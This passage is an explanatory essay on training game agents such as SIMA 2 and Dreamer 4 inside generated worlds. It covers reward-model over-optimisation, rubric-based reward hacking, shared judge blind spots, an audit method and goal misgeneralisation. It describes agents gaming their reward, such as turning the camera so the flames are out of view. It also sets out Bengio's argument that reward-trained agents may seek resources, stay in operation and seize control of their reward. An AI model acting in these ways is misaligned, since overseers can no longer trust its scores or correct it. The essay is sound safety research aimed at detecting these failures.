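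How much a world model forgets depends on its design. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) had agents return to rooms they had visited earlier and compared the predicted room with the true one. Two of the four world models tested lost almost all their ability to retrieve earlier context once that context included frames they had generated themselves. Genie 3 generates every frame after the opening image. It clearly remembers some of these frames, since its worlds stay largely consistent for minutes, but the result shows that how well a model remembers true frames does not reliably predict how well it remembers generated ones.

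In the chocolate shelf example, the video does contain evidence of the change. Gemini might still miss it, because it would have to compare frames more than a minute apart. It might also attribute the difference to the agent overlooking the lollipop the first time, which is the usual explanation in a normal shop. The rubric should deduct points for turning on the spot, but perhaps not enough to bring the score below 50.

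Tasks that involve handling objects are riskier. If the instruction is to pick up the lollipop and the lollipop vanishes while briefly out of view, the video may look like a successful pickup. Navigation tasks are therefore a sensible place to start, and they are also most of what Genie 3 allows.

A developer can estimate the size of the problem before training. Genie 3 accepts an opening image, so they can start the same shop many times and repeat the same key presses. If the lollipop appears in a different place each time, its position was never fixed, and reaching it is weak evidence of skill at searching. The developer can also prompt the reward model to flag attempts in which an object appears, vanishes or changes in a place the video has already shown, and exclude them from training.

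### Dreamer 4 and practice inside a model of Minecraft

Other researchers at Google DeepMind have trained an agent, Dreamer 4, inside a world model of a single game, Minecraft. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) argue that models like Genie 3 still don't capture object interactions and game mechanics precisely enough to be much use for training successful agents.

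Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after training only on existing recordings of the game. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers then tested the agent in Minecraft itself, a kind of test that the Genie 3 experiment lacks.

Researchers trained Dreamer 4 in three phases. In the first, the world model learned to predict video, some of it paired with actions. In the second, they added a policy, which learned to copy the recorded players, and a reward model, which learned to predict the rewards in the data. Both take a task as input. In the third, the policy practised inside the world model. The world model generated what happened next, the reward model supplied the rewards, and only the policy and a part that predicts future rewards continued to learn.

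Hafner and colleagues designed the network so that the policy and the reward model can use information from the world model, but the task cannot directly influence the world model's predictions. They call this crucial. Without this restriction, the world model could learn that recordings labelled "mine a diamond" tend to contain diamonds, and predict a diamond whatever the agent did.

They also discouraged the policy from straying far from the way people play. During practice, training minimises

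$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the generated game, $D^+$ contains the steps that turned out at least as well as predicted, and $D^-$ contains the ones that turned out worse. The first two terms make the actions in $D^-$ less likely and those in $D^+$ more likely, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives them equal weight. The last term compares the policy with $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy made before practice began. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. $N$ is the total number of steps, and the researchers set $\beta$ to 0.3.

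Suppose there are two possible actions, and the frozen copy chooses the unusual one 1% of the time. If practice raises this to 5%, the divergence is about 0.04. If practice raises it to 50%, the divergence is about 1.6, roughly 40 times as much. Small changes to the policy therefore incur little penalty, but behaviour that people hardly ever show will become common only if its benefit is large.

This should also help against exploitation, because it keeps the agent close to situations that the recordings cover, where the world model's predictions are most likely to be right. An odd movement that extinguishes fireballs would receive a high penalty. But this also gives the agent less freedom to discover a good strategy that people don't use. A developer who runs SIMA 2's practice in generated worlds could add a similar penalty for behaving differently from the initial agent, though the *SIMA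 2* report does not mention one.

Dreamer 4 still relied on a learned reward model during practice. Hafner and colleagues state on their project page that this model learned to identify success accurately even in imagined scenes. The diamonds the agent obtained in the actual game are stronger evidence, since an agent that had merely exploited flaws in the world model or the reward model would have been unlikely to obtain any.

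### Genie 4

Google introduced Genie 4, a successor to Genie 3, on 27 October 2026, at first for selected testers. It generates sound as well as pictures, and users can change a running world by typing. On 18 November, Google began opening it to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* reports that visual details and object permanence can still drift, more noticeably in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves through a scene. This is the weakness that matters most for the lollipop, because a navigation task requires moving through a scene. Sessions still last only a few minutes.

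*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) lists errors that viewers spotted in Google's demonstration videos. A castle tower changed from square to round, and a motorcyclist gained a helmet although the prompt said he had none. These observations are informal and don't provide a measured error rate. But if the task were to follow the rider without a helmet, a change like that would make the task impossible halfway through.

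As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that trained an agent in Genie 4. Google DeepMind lists generating worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills as one of the model's future applications.

The closest published work is a robotics demonstration. Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan, and Genie 4 receives its steps as text captions while generating the scene. Unlike Genie 3 in the SIMA 2 experiment, the simulator therefore has information about the robot's goal. If a caption describes the robot lifting a piece from a board, Genie 4 may show the piece rising even if the robot's movements would not have lifted it. Such a video is useful for illustrating a plan but would be poor evidence that the robot can carry it out.

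Genie 4 also depends more on Gemini. According to Popular AI, a Gemini model watches the generated frames, plans the next steps and checks whether they have happened. If DeepMind ran SIMA 2's practice cycle in Genie 4 with this feature switched on, Gemini models would help produce the outcome of an attempt and then score it. If the two models shared blind spots, the reward model would probably miss some of the simulator's mistakes.

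## How to check that higher scores mean better play

The agent's scores rose with practice in ASKA and in Genie 3's worlds, but those scores came from the same reward model that DeepMind used to train the agent. Measuring the reward model's accuracy before training doesn't show whether higher scores mean better play, because training changes the attempts that the reward model scores.

### Why an accurate reward model can stop being accurate

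Suppose the task is "Extinguish the campfire", and the agent puts the fire out in only 1% of its attempts. In another 1%, it walks up to the fire and then turns so that the flames are out of view. The other 98% are obvious failures. The reward model passes 90% of the real successes, 2% of the obvious failures, and 95% of the attempts that hide the flames. It is still 97% accurate on this mixture, because attempts that hide the flames are so rare.

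A developer now trains the agent on the attempts that passed. For simplicity, we assume the next version produces each type of attempt in the same proportion as in that training data.

| Version of the agent | Fire put out | Flames hidden | Obvious failure | Attempts passed | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1% | 1% | 98% | 4% | 97% |
| After one round | 24% | 25% | 51% | 46% | 73% |
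| After two rounds | 46% | 52% | 2% | 91% | 46% |

The reward model is the same in every row. Its accuracy halves because training has made a rare type of failure common. This can happen even if the agent has no idea what a reward model is, because training reinforces any behaviour that the reward model passes.

Hiding the flames is *reward hacking*, behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Over-optimisation* means training against an imperfect reward for so long that the true result gets worse. The agent in the table hacks its reward but is not yet over-optimised, because its real success rate also rises, from 1% to 46%. Its scores alone don't show how much of the improvement is real.

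### The over-optimisation curve

The standard measurement of this effect comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied language models that answered written prompts. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on about 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

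The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The researchers measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. When they used reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

and when they generated $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, it followed

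$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears off. The second formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, picking the highest-scoring of about 150 answers gives the best result. Picking the highest-scoring of 24 million would be no better than taking one at random, because its high score would come from the proxy's mistakes.

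Larger proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one in Dreamer 4, did not help. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

They also considered the effect of random noise alone. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1 point better. The gap between the two scores widens as the proxy score rises, but the gold score never falls. A fall must therefore have some other cause, such as answers unlike those the proxy learned from. A developer therefore has reason to investigate when the gap widens, and to stop training when an independent score falls.

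The proxies in these experiments were GPT-3-style models trained on comparisons. SIMA 2's reward model is much more capable and works from a written rubric, so the exact curve may not apply to it.

### Does it happen with model judges and rubrics?

The closest recent experiment to SIMA 2's practice uses simulated robots. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy using only the judgments of a vision-language model that watched its attempts and decided whether they succeeded. On a nut-fitting task, the predicted reward rose during training, but the policy did not complete the task in any of five runs. The model often marked attempts as successful too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. Someone who saw only the reward curve would have thought the policy was learning, as with the robot policies trained on GPT-5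 and Gemini rewards in *SOLE-R1*.

Most other recent experiments train language models to write answers, and use a model judge to mark each answer against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another developer, graded answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

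Yang and colleagues look for scores that move apart during training. They draw no conclusions from the size of the gap, because the stronger judge makes mistakes too. A judge that always scores 20 points too high shifts its whole curve up by 20 points, but this cannot make one curve fall while the other rises.

As a remedy, they left out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion was a steady target. This raised the final score on science questions from 46% to about 53%. The score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, so the remedy slowed the hacking but did not prevent it.

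A better judge makes a larger difference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), three leading models from different developers checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

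Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward the wrong thing if the rubric leaves something out. After training with the stronger judge on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more incorrect claims. A game rubric could have a similar flaw if it rewards completing the task directly but doesn't penalise burning the village's stock of wood along the way.

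A flaw in the judge doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a judge biases, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. Hacking appeared in six of their eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never appeared in the other two, perhaps because the model rarely produced the rewarded behaviour by chance. Where hacking did appear, it could leave the model worse than before training. One model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before any training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

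Wang and colleagues also found that hacking started sooner when the rewarded behaviour tended to occur in good answers anyway. This is a reason to watch directedness in SIMA 2's rubric, because walking purposefully usually accompanies success. Training will therefore reinforce it early, even in attempts where the agent walks to the wrong place. A short training run without hacking is also weak evidence about a longer one, because the agent may not yet have found the flaw.

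### Do models from one family share blind spots?

SIMA 2's task setter, agent and reward model are all Gemini models. Suppose Gemini tends to misidentify ASKA's rain collector as a well. When the rain collector is in view, the task setter generates the task "go to the well". The agent walks to the rain collector, and the reward model gives it a high score. Because all three models make the same mistake, nothing in the loop reveals it.

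The risk depends on whether the agent and the reward model make their mistakes in the same scenes. If each misidentifies the object in 20% of scenes, both are wrong in 4% of scenes when their errors are independent, and in 20% when they are wrong in exactly the same scenes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of overlap in language models. A simple version of their measure is

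$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would match on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of questions. If they actually match on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of each model's confidence.

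Nine models judged written answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the judged models' actual accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

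Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger models gained more when the weaker ones made different mistakes from theirs. A reward model from another family might therefore help SIMA 2 improve more and also be a better check on it. However, these results are correlations, and they measured similarity between models on multiple-choice questions.

Later tests support the finding about shared errors, but the evidence for favouritism within model families is mixed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models also made similar errors when they came from different companies. When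 models acted as judges, they overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own family, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found no detectable favouritism in a DeepSeek judge, which gave higher scores than Gemini 3 Flash by about the same amount whichever family had written the answer. Favouritism is therefore not universal, but even a judge that is fair to every family can misread the same scenes as other models in its own family.

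A judge from another developer is only partly independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families doesn't make errors independent if every judge gets the same prompt. Polling one model several times helps even less. *ZeroGUI* (2025), which trains computer-use agents on tasks and rewards from a model, takes a majority vote over several judgements by its reward model. This removes occasional errors, but not those the model makes consistently, such as mistaking a rain collector for a well.

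None of these studies tested an agent and a reward model in a 3D game. SIMA 2 has also had a lot of gameplay training, which may have corrected some mistakes that the reward model still makes. SIMA 2's agent and reward model could plausibly share blind spots, but no one has measured the overlap.

### An audit, in order

An audit needs a fixed set of tasks and saved copies of the agent from several generations. The developer should keep the audit's results out of training. If the developer trains on them, or keeps choosing the copy that does best in the audit, the agent starts to adapt to the audit's mistakes as well.

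The developer should begin with blind human ratings. They draw attempts at random from each generation and mix them together. The raters see the video and the instruction, but not the score or the generation. They shouldn't see the rubric either, because they would then be likely to miss whatever it omits. Several people should rate each video and be able to answer "can't tell" when the outcome is off screen.

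The number of ratings determines how precise the result is. If a share $p$ of $n$ independent attempts succeed, the usual 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the agent succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts, the margin of error is 9 points, so its true success rate probably lies between 61% and 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many attempts. If all 100 attempts were at the same three tasks, they would also provide little evidence of how well the agent does at any other task.

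Where the game allows it, the developer should next use **programmatic checks**. Code that looks for a message on the screen can check thousands of attempts, and with 2,000 attempts the margin of error at a 70% success rate shrinks to about 2 points. The developer should first compare the code's results with the human ratings, since code can be wrong too. The main limitation is that the tasks code can check are often those with a clear sign of success on the screen. These are also the easiest for a reward model to judge, so it may look more accurate on them than it is on other tasks.

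The third check is a **reward model from another developer**, with a differently worded prompt and no access to the original rubric. It may be too expensive to use on every training attempt. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as their training judge, so they used it only at intervals. The two reward models may make the same error, so their agreement is weak evidence that both are right. Disagreement is more useful because at least one of them must be wrong, and the developer can send those videos to human raters. These ratings should stay separate from the random sample, because including them would bias it.

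After that, the developer can give the agent **impossible tasks**, on which any pass is an error. In a new game of ASKA, for example, "Go to sleep in the shelter" is impossible if the time limit is too short to build a shelter. The tasks should resemble those the agent has practised, so that it behaves as usual. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that benchmarks now use impossible tasks similarly to test whether rubrics reject misleading written answers.

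If the reward model passes none of 100 such attempts, its error rate on them could still be about 3%. A reward model that wrongly passes a share $f$ of them would pass none of 100 with probability $(1-f)^{100}$, which is 5% when $f \approx 3\%$. The result also applies only to the generation that made the attempts, because a later one may have learned a behaviour that the reward model wrongly passes.

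Impossible tasks don't test whether the reward model rejects near misses, such as an agent that reaches the berry bush but picks nothing. Gumbsch and colleagues cut successful demonstrations into clips that stopped at different points, so most clips ended before the task was complete. A second model then rewrote the reward model's instructions until the reward model made fewer mistakes on the clips, mainly by accepting fewer failures. A game developer could similarly test near misses by cutting recordings of skilled players just before they finish and counting how many of these clips the reward model accepts.

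The last step is to plot the gap between the reward model's success rate and the independent one for each generation. Both rates must be shares of attempts that succeeded, not average rubric scores.

### An invented case

A developer could have people rate 100 random attempts from the first generation and 100 from the last, then compare their ratings with the reward model's scores for the same attempts.

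| | First generation | Last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the reward model | 22% | 95% |
| Successful according to people | 20% | 70% |
| Gap | 2 points | 25 points |

The agent gained 73 points as scored by the reward model and 50 as rated by humans. The margin of error on the 50-point gain is only about 12 points, so the agent has clearly become much better at the tasks. But the reward model's scores overstate the gain by almost half.

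The reward model now does worse on failures than the gap suggests. In the last generation, it passed 95 attempts, of which at most 70 were real successes, so it passed at least 25 of the 30 failures. In the first generation, if it passed 18 of the 20 successes, it passed only 4 of the 80 failures. The reward model is now nearly useless for further training because it can hardly distinguish the remaining failures from successes.

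This could happen even if the agent hasn't learned a trick like hiding the flames. A better agent comes closer to finishing the tasks it fails, and a near miss is harder to judge than a failure where the agent gets stuck behind a tree. The developer has to watch the failed attempts that were scored as successes to find out which has happened. If the agent keeps stopping one step short, a clearer description of success may be enough. If it has learned to turn the camera away, the developer should also remove those attempts from the store and retrain from an earlier generation.

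Suppose in the next generation the reward model's rate rises to 97% while the human rate falls from 70% to 62%. This would look like the part of Gao and colleagues' curve after the peak, where further optimisation lowers the true score. But with 100 ratings per generation, the margin of error on the 8-point fall is about 13 points, so the fall could be chance. The developer would need about 270 ratings per generation to reduce the margin to 8 points. It would be sensible to pause training while people rate more videos, since continuing could make the agent worse.

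### Which of these checks the SIMA 2 report contains

The *SIMA 2* report contains parts of this audit, but mostly for the agent before it practised.

| Check | In the report | Not in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Five raters per video in six of the training games, and preferences used to tune the rubric | Ratings of attempts in ASKA or Genie 3 after practice |
| Programmatic checks | Results in ASKA for SIMA 1 and the initial SIMA 2 | Results in ASKA after practice |
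| Another developer's reward model | Nothing | Any comparison |
| Impossible tasks | Nothing | Any test |
| Gap over generations | The reward model's scores for successive generations | An independent success rate to set beside them |

The experienced ASKA players' scores don't fill these gaps, because they come from the same reward model.

The technology-tree test is the only result after practice that doesn't depend on the reward model, and it shows that at least some of the improvement in ASKA is real. The Genie 3 experiment has no comparable result. Most coded checks won't work there, so human ratings would be the most direct test.

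Missing checks are not evidence of reward hacking. DeepMind may have run some without publishing them, and it presents its self-improvement experiments as initial steps. If DeepMind kept the older generations of the agent, it could measure the gap between Gemini's scores and actual task success in ASKA with fairly little work, by running its existing programmatic checks on each generation.

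## Whether this training makes the agent more goal-directed

An agent that passes more tasks after practice may have gained new skills, or it may be making fuller use of skills it already had. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines *goal-directedness* as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal.

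Goal-directedness in this sense is different from competence, since a beginner at chess can use everything they know and still lose. It also doesn't require lasting goals of one's own. An assistant may search hard for a user's lost keys, then stop as soon as the user finds them.

### Measuring it

Everitt and colleagues turn the definition into a ratio:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

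Here $R_\pi$ is the agent's result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of choosing actions at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities. A ratio of 1 means full goal-directedness, and 0 means the agent does no better than random.

The difficult part is estimating $R_{\text{full}}$, which the researchers did by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a language model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error. The researchers tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only job, then simulated the towers it would build with estimates of that accuracy.

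All eight models, which date from 2025 or earlier, took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed. In another task, no model performed perfectly, but two were highly goal-directed, doing nearly as well as their separate abilities predicted.

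The same method would work in ASKA. Suppose "Gather the berries" has three steps: spotting a bush, reaching it and picking the berries. Before practice, the agent manages each step 90% of the time when tested on it alone, so it would succeed about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$) if it made full use of its abilities. If it succeeds only 50% of the time and random play never succeeds, its goal-directedness is $0.50/0.729 \approx 0.69$. After practice, it manages each step 98% of the time, so full use of its abilities would give 94%, and it succeeds 65% of the time. Its goal-directedness is still $0.65/0.941 \approx 0.69$, even though its success rate has risen by 15 percentage points.

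The ratio covers only the goal in the instruction. Everitt and colleagues point out that models may also have goals from earlier training, such as keeping their output short, which could conflict with measuring blocks carefully. Finding such goals requires other tests.

### Agents trained to win one game

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, both from 2019, are useful comparisons because their developers trained each to win a single game. OpenAI Five started from random weights and learned Dota 2 by playing against itself. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, first learned to copy recorded human games.

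| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | SIMA 2 during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | The game's rules, plus rewards its developers chose | The game's rules | An instruction for each attempt |
| Before training on reward | Random weights | Imitation of human players | Gemini's pretraining, then gameplay training in other games |
| Main effect of reward | Builds nearly all of its skill | Improves on human play | Adapts existing skills to a new game |

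OpenAI Five had no input for giving it a different goal, such as exploring the map, and its weights led it to pursue victory in every match. SIMA 2's policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid l, h_t)$, takes the goal as an input, $l$. An agent that always walked to the campfire would fail when told to gather berries, so practice on varied instructions rewards behaviour that depends on the instruction.

Some of the reward may not depend on the instruction, however. The score can be written as

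$$S(\tau, l) = S_{\text{task}}(\tau, l) + S_{\text{common}}(\tau),$$

where the second term covers anything that raises the score in every video, such as moving briskly. Training on the first term makes the agent follow instructions better. Training on the second builds a fixed tendency into the weights, much as training on a game's score does. A developer looking for unintended lasting goals should start with the second term.

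### What the rubric encourages

SIMA 2's rubric lowers the score for unnecessary actions. On simple tasks this probably encourages goal-directedness, because an agent that is asked to gather berries but wanders past them is not using its abilities to pursue that goal.

On tasks that require searching, this training could make the agent less goal-directed. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested fell short mainly because they gathered too little information. An agent that climbs a hill to look for the rain collector is gathering information, but the reward model may score the detour as unnecessary. Training would then favour walking in the first plausible direction. This is worth checking because SIMA 2 already tended to fail in new games by exploring badly.

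DeepMind also wanted the agent to stop when it had finished a task, which an agent trained to collect as many berries as possible would have no reason to do. According to the *SIMA 2* report, testing whether the agent stays still shows whether it recognises that a task is complete and whether users can readily give it one task after another.

The rubric should also encourage the agent to stop, since anything it does after finishing is unnecessary. But if the recording ends at the moment of success, the reward model can't score what the agent does next, and practice has no direct effect on stopping.

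Even if an agent stops when it finishes a task, it may not stop when told to. For example, it might stand still once it has the berries but ignore "leave the berries" when it is halfway to the bush.

### The case that rewarding outcomes breeds agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that training AI systems to maximise reward can produce agents with goals that nobody intended. Training searches for a policy that earns a high reward, and a policy can earn one without pursuing what its developers intended. Some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any main goal, so a sufficiently capable agent may pursue them whatever its task.

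An agent that understood its own training might also try to take control of the reward. Bengio and colleagues compare such an agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once grown, the bear can take the fish from the trainer's hands.

In their view, imitation does not avoid the problem, because people have goals and a model trained on human text may reproduce them. SIMA 2's training included both imitation and reinforcement learning.

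Bengio and colleagues describe three components of agency, each a matter of degree: intelligence, the range of actions available, and goal-directedness. They argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome in the world to another, which is broader than Everitt and colleagues' ratio. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed in this sense, whereas a language model trained only to predict text is not. Instructions or further training can still make the language model behave as if it were.

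SIMA 2 is an agent by this account, but its actions are limited to a game. Its reward comes from a separate model that watches a video. The agent can mislead that model by hiding a campfire's flames, but it cannot overwrite the score unless it can get out of the game. Bengio and colleagues accept that agents with narrow abilities and few available actions might be safe to operate. SIMA 2's actions are more limited than its abilities, since it retains much of Gemini's general knowledge and its keyboard-and-mouse interface could in principle operate other software.

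They propose an alternative to agents called *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. One part would generate possible explanations of the available data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system would keep no memory between questions. People could use it for research, or to block another AI system's action if the estimated probability of harm was too high.

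LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio helps lead, summarises a more formal version of its proposal in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Training would reward the predictor for how well its hypotheses explain the data, never for the effects of its answers on the world. LawZero argues that, under stated assumptions, this makes hidden goals in the predictor extremely unlikely. The argument does not cover human misuse or larger agents built on the predictor.

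A Scientist AI could not replace SIMA 2, because it is a predictor and does not play games. It could do the reward model's job by estimating the probability that SIMA 2 had completed a task, such as putting out a campfire. But *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) notes that the guarantees for such a predictor do not prevent anyone from using it as part of an agentic system. If DeepMind trained SIMA 2 on an honest predictor's scores, there might be fewer scoring errors to exploit, but DeepMind would still be training an agent on outcomes.

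### The case that practice mainly improves instruction-following

For the current SIMA 2, it seems more likely that practice only makes it better at carrying out the instruction it has just received.

The reward model scores one attempt at a time. Suppose the agent is gathering berries and passes wood that would be useful for a later shelter. Picking up the wood may lower the score because the current task doesn't require it. If training uses only the score for that attempt, the agent gets no credit for making a later task easier. This kind of practice discourages stockpiling, a simple form of the resource-seeking that worries Bengio and colleagues.

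Whether this training makes the agent more goal-directed depends on how long an attempt lasts. If DeepMind scored a whole hour of play on whether the agent built a shelter, collecting wood early would help the agent score well. The same training method could then reward longer plans and more general subgoals.

SIMA 2 also has a short memory. According to the *SIMA 2* report, the instructions it follows often relate to the immediate task rather than to what the user said earlier. DeepMind paired SIMA 2 with the larger Gemini Pro model for a demonstration in which a user said, "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you," and then gave a series of commands. If SIMA 2 alone has trouble keeping track of a user's earlier instructions, it is unlikely to carry out a long plan of its own.

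An agent with a short memory can still have lasting goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state that keeps track of it, but an agent's weights can do this. A chess network, for example, can play to win without remembering earlier games. When Gemini Pro directs SIMA 2, the running summary Gemini Pro keeps also gives the combined system a longer memory than SIMA 2 has alone.

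### When "go to the campfire" becomes "go to the brightest object"

Training can also give an agent the wrong goal even when every score is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In one example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

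*CoinRun* (2023) defines this using two rewards, the intended reward $R$ and another reward $R'$. The agent behaves as if it were maximising $R'$ both in training and in the new setting. In training, an agent maximising $R$ would behave the same way, so the difference shows only in the new setting.

Suppose SIMA 2 practises "Go to the campfire" only at night, and the campfire is the brightest object in 95% of the scenes. In the other 5%, a torch is brighter. One agent has learned to go to the campfire and another to go to the brightest object. Each reaches its own target 90% of the time.

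| What the agent learned | Success at night | Success at midday |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the campfire | 90% | 90% |
| Go to the brightest object | 85.5% | About 0% |

With 100 attempts per agent, the margin of error on the difference at night is about 9 points, so a gap of 4.5 points would be easy to miss. At midday, the brightest thing is the sunlight on a lake. The second agent walks around the rocks, avoids a wolf and stops at the water's edge.

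*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from *capability misgeneralisation*, in which the agent acts incompetently in a new setting, for example by getting stuck behind a rock. Improving the agent's skills may help with incompetence but make goal misgeneralisation worse, because an agent that navigates better would reach the wrong destination more reliably.

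A more accurate reward model would not solve the problem, because in the 95% of night scenes where the campfire is brightest, both agents should get the same score for reaching it. Training can favour one goal over the other only in the scenes with a brighter torch.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) shows a similar failure in a 3D world. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that used the wrong order, the agent followed the new expert despite receiving negative rewards.

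According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), goal misgeneralization occurs only when training has too little variety or when a substitute goal matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. A developer can address both by setting campfire tasks at midday and placing torches near some of the fires. If the developer asked for the torch in some attempts and the campfire in others, all from the same starting point, the results would reveal an agent that always goes to the brighter one.

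SIMA 2 has an advantage over the agent in the coin example because it understood the word "campfire" before it practised in ASKA. On its first visits, it saw something in the distance, wrote that it might be a campfire, and went to check. Practice would have to override its understanding of the word before SIMA 2 treated every bright object as a campfire.

The task setter could still lead the agent to learn a substitute goal that works for many instructions. It chooses tasks from the current view, so it may tend to name whatever stands out. If the target is usually the most noticeable object, the agent can learn to go to that object whether the instruction mentions a campfire, a hut or a rain collector. Varying the instructions would reveal this only if some of them named less noticeable objects in the same view.

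### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

Learning to exploit a reward in one task may also affect how a model behaves in others. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that language models that learned reward hacking on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

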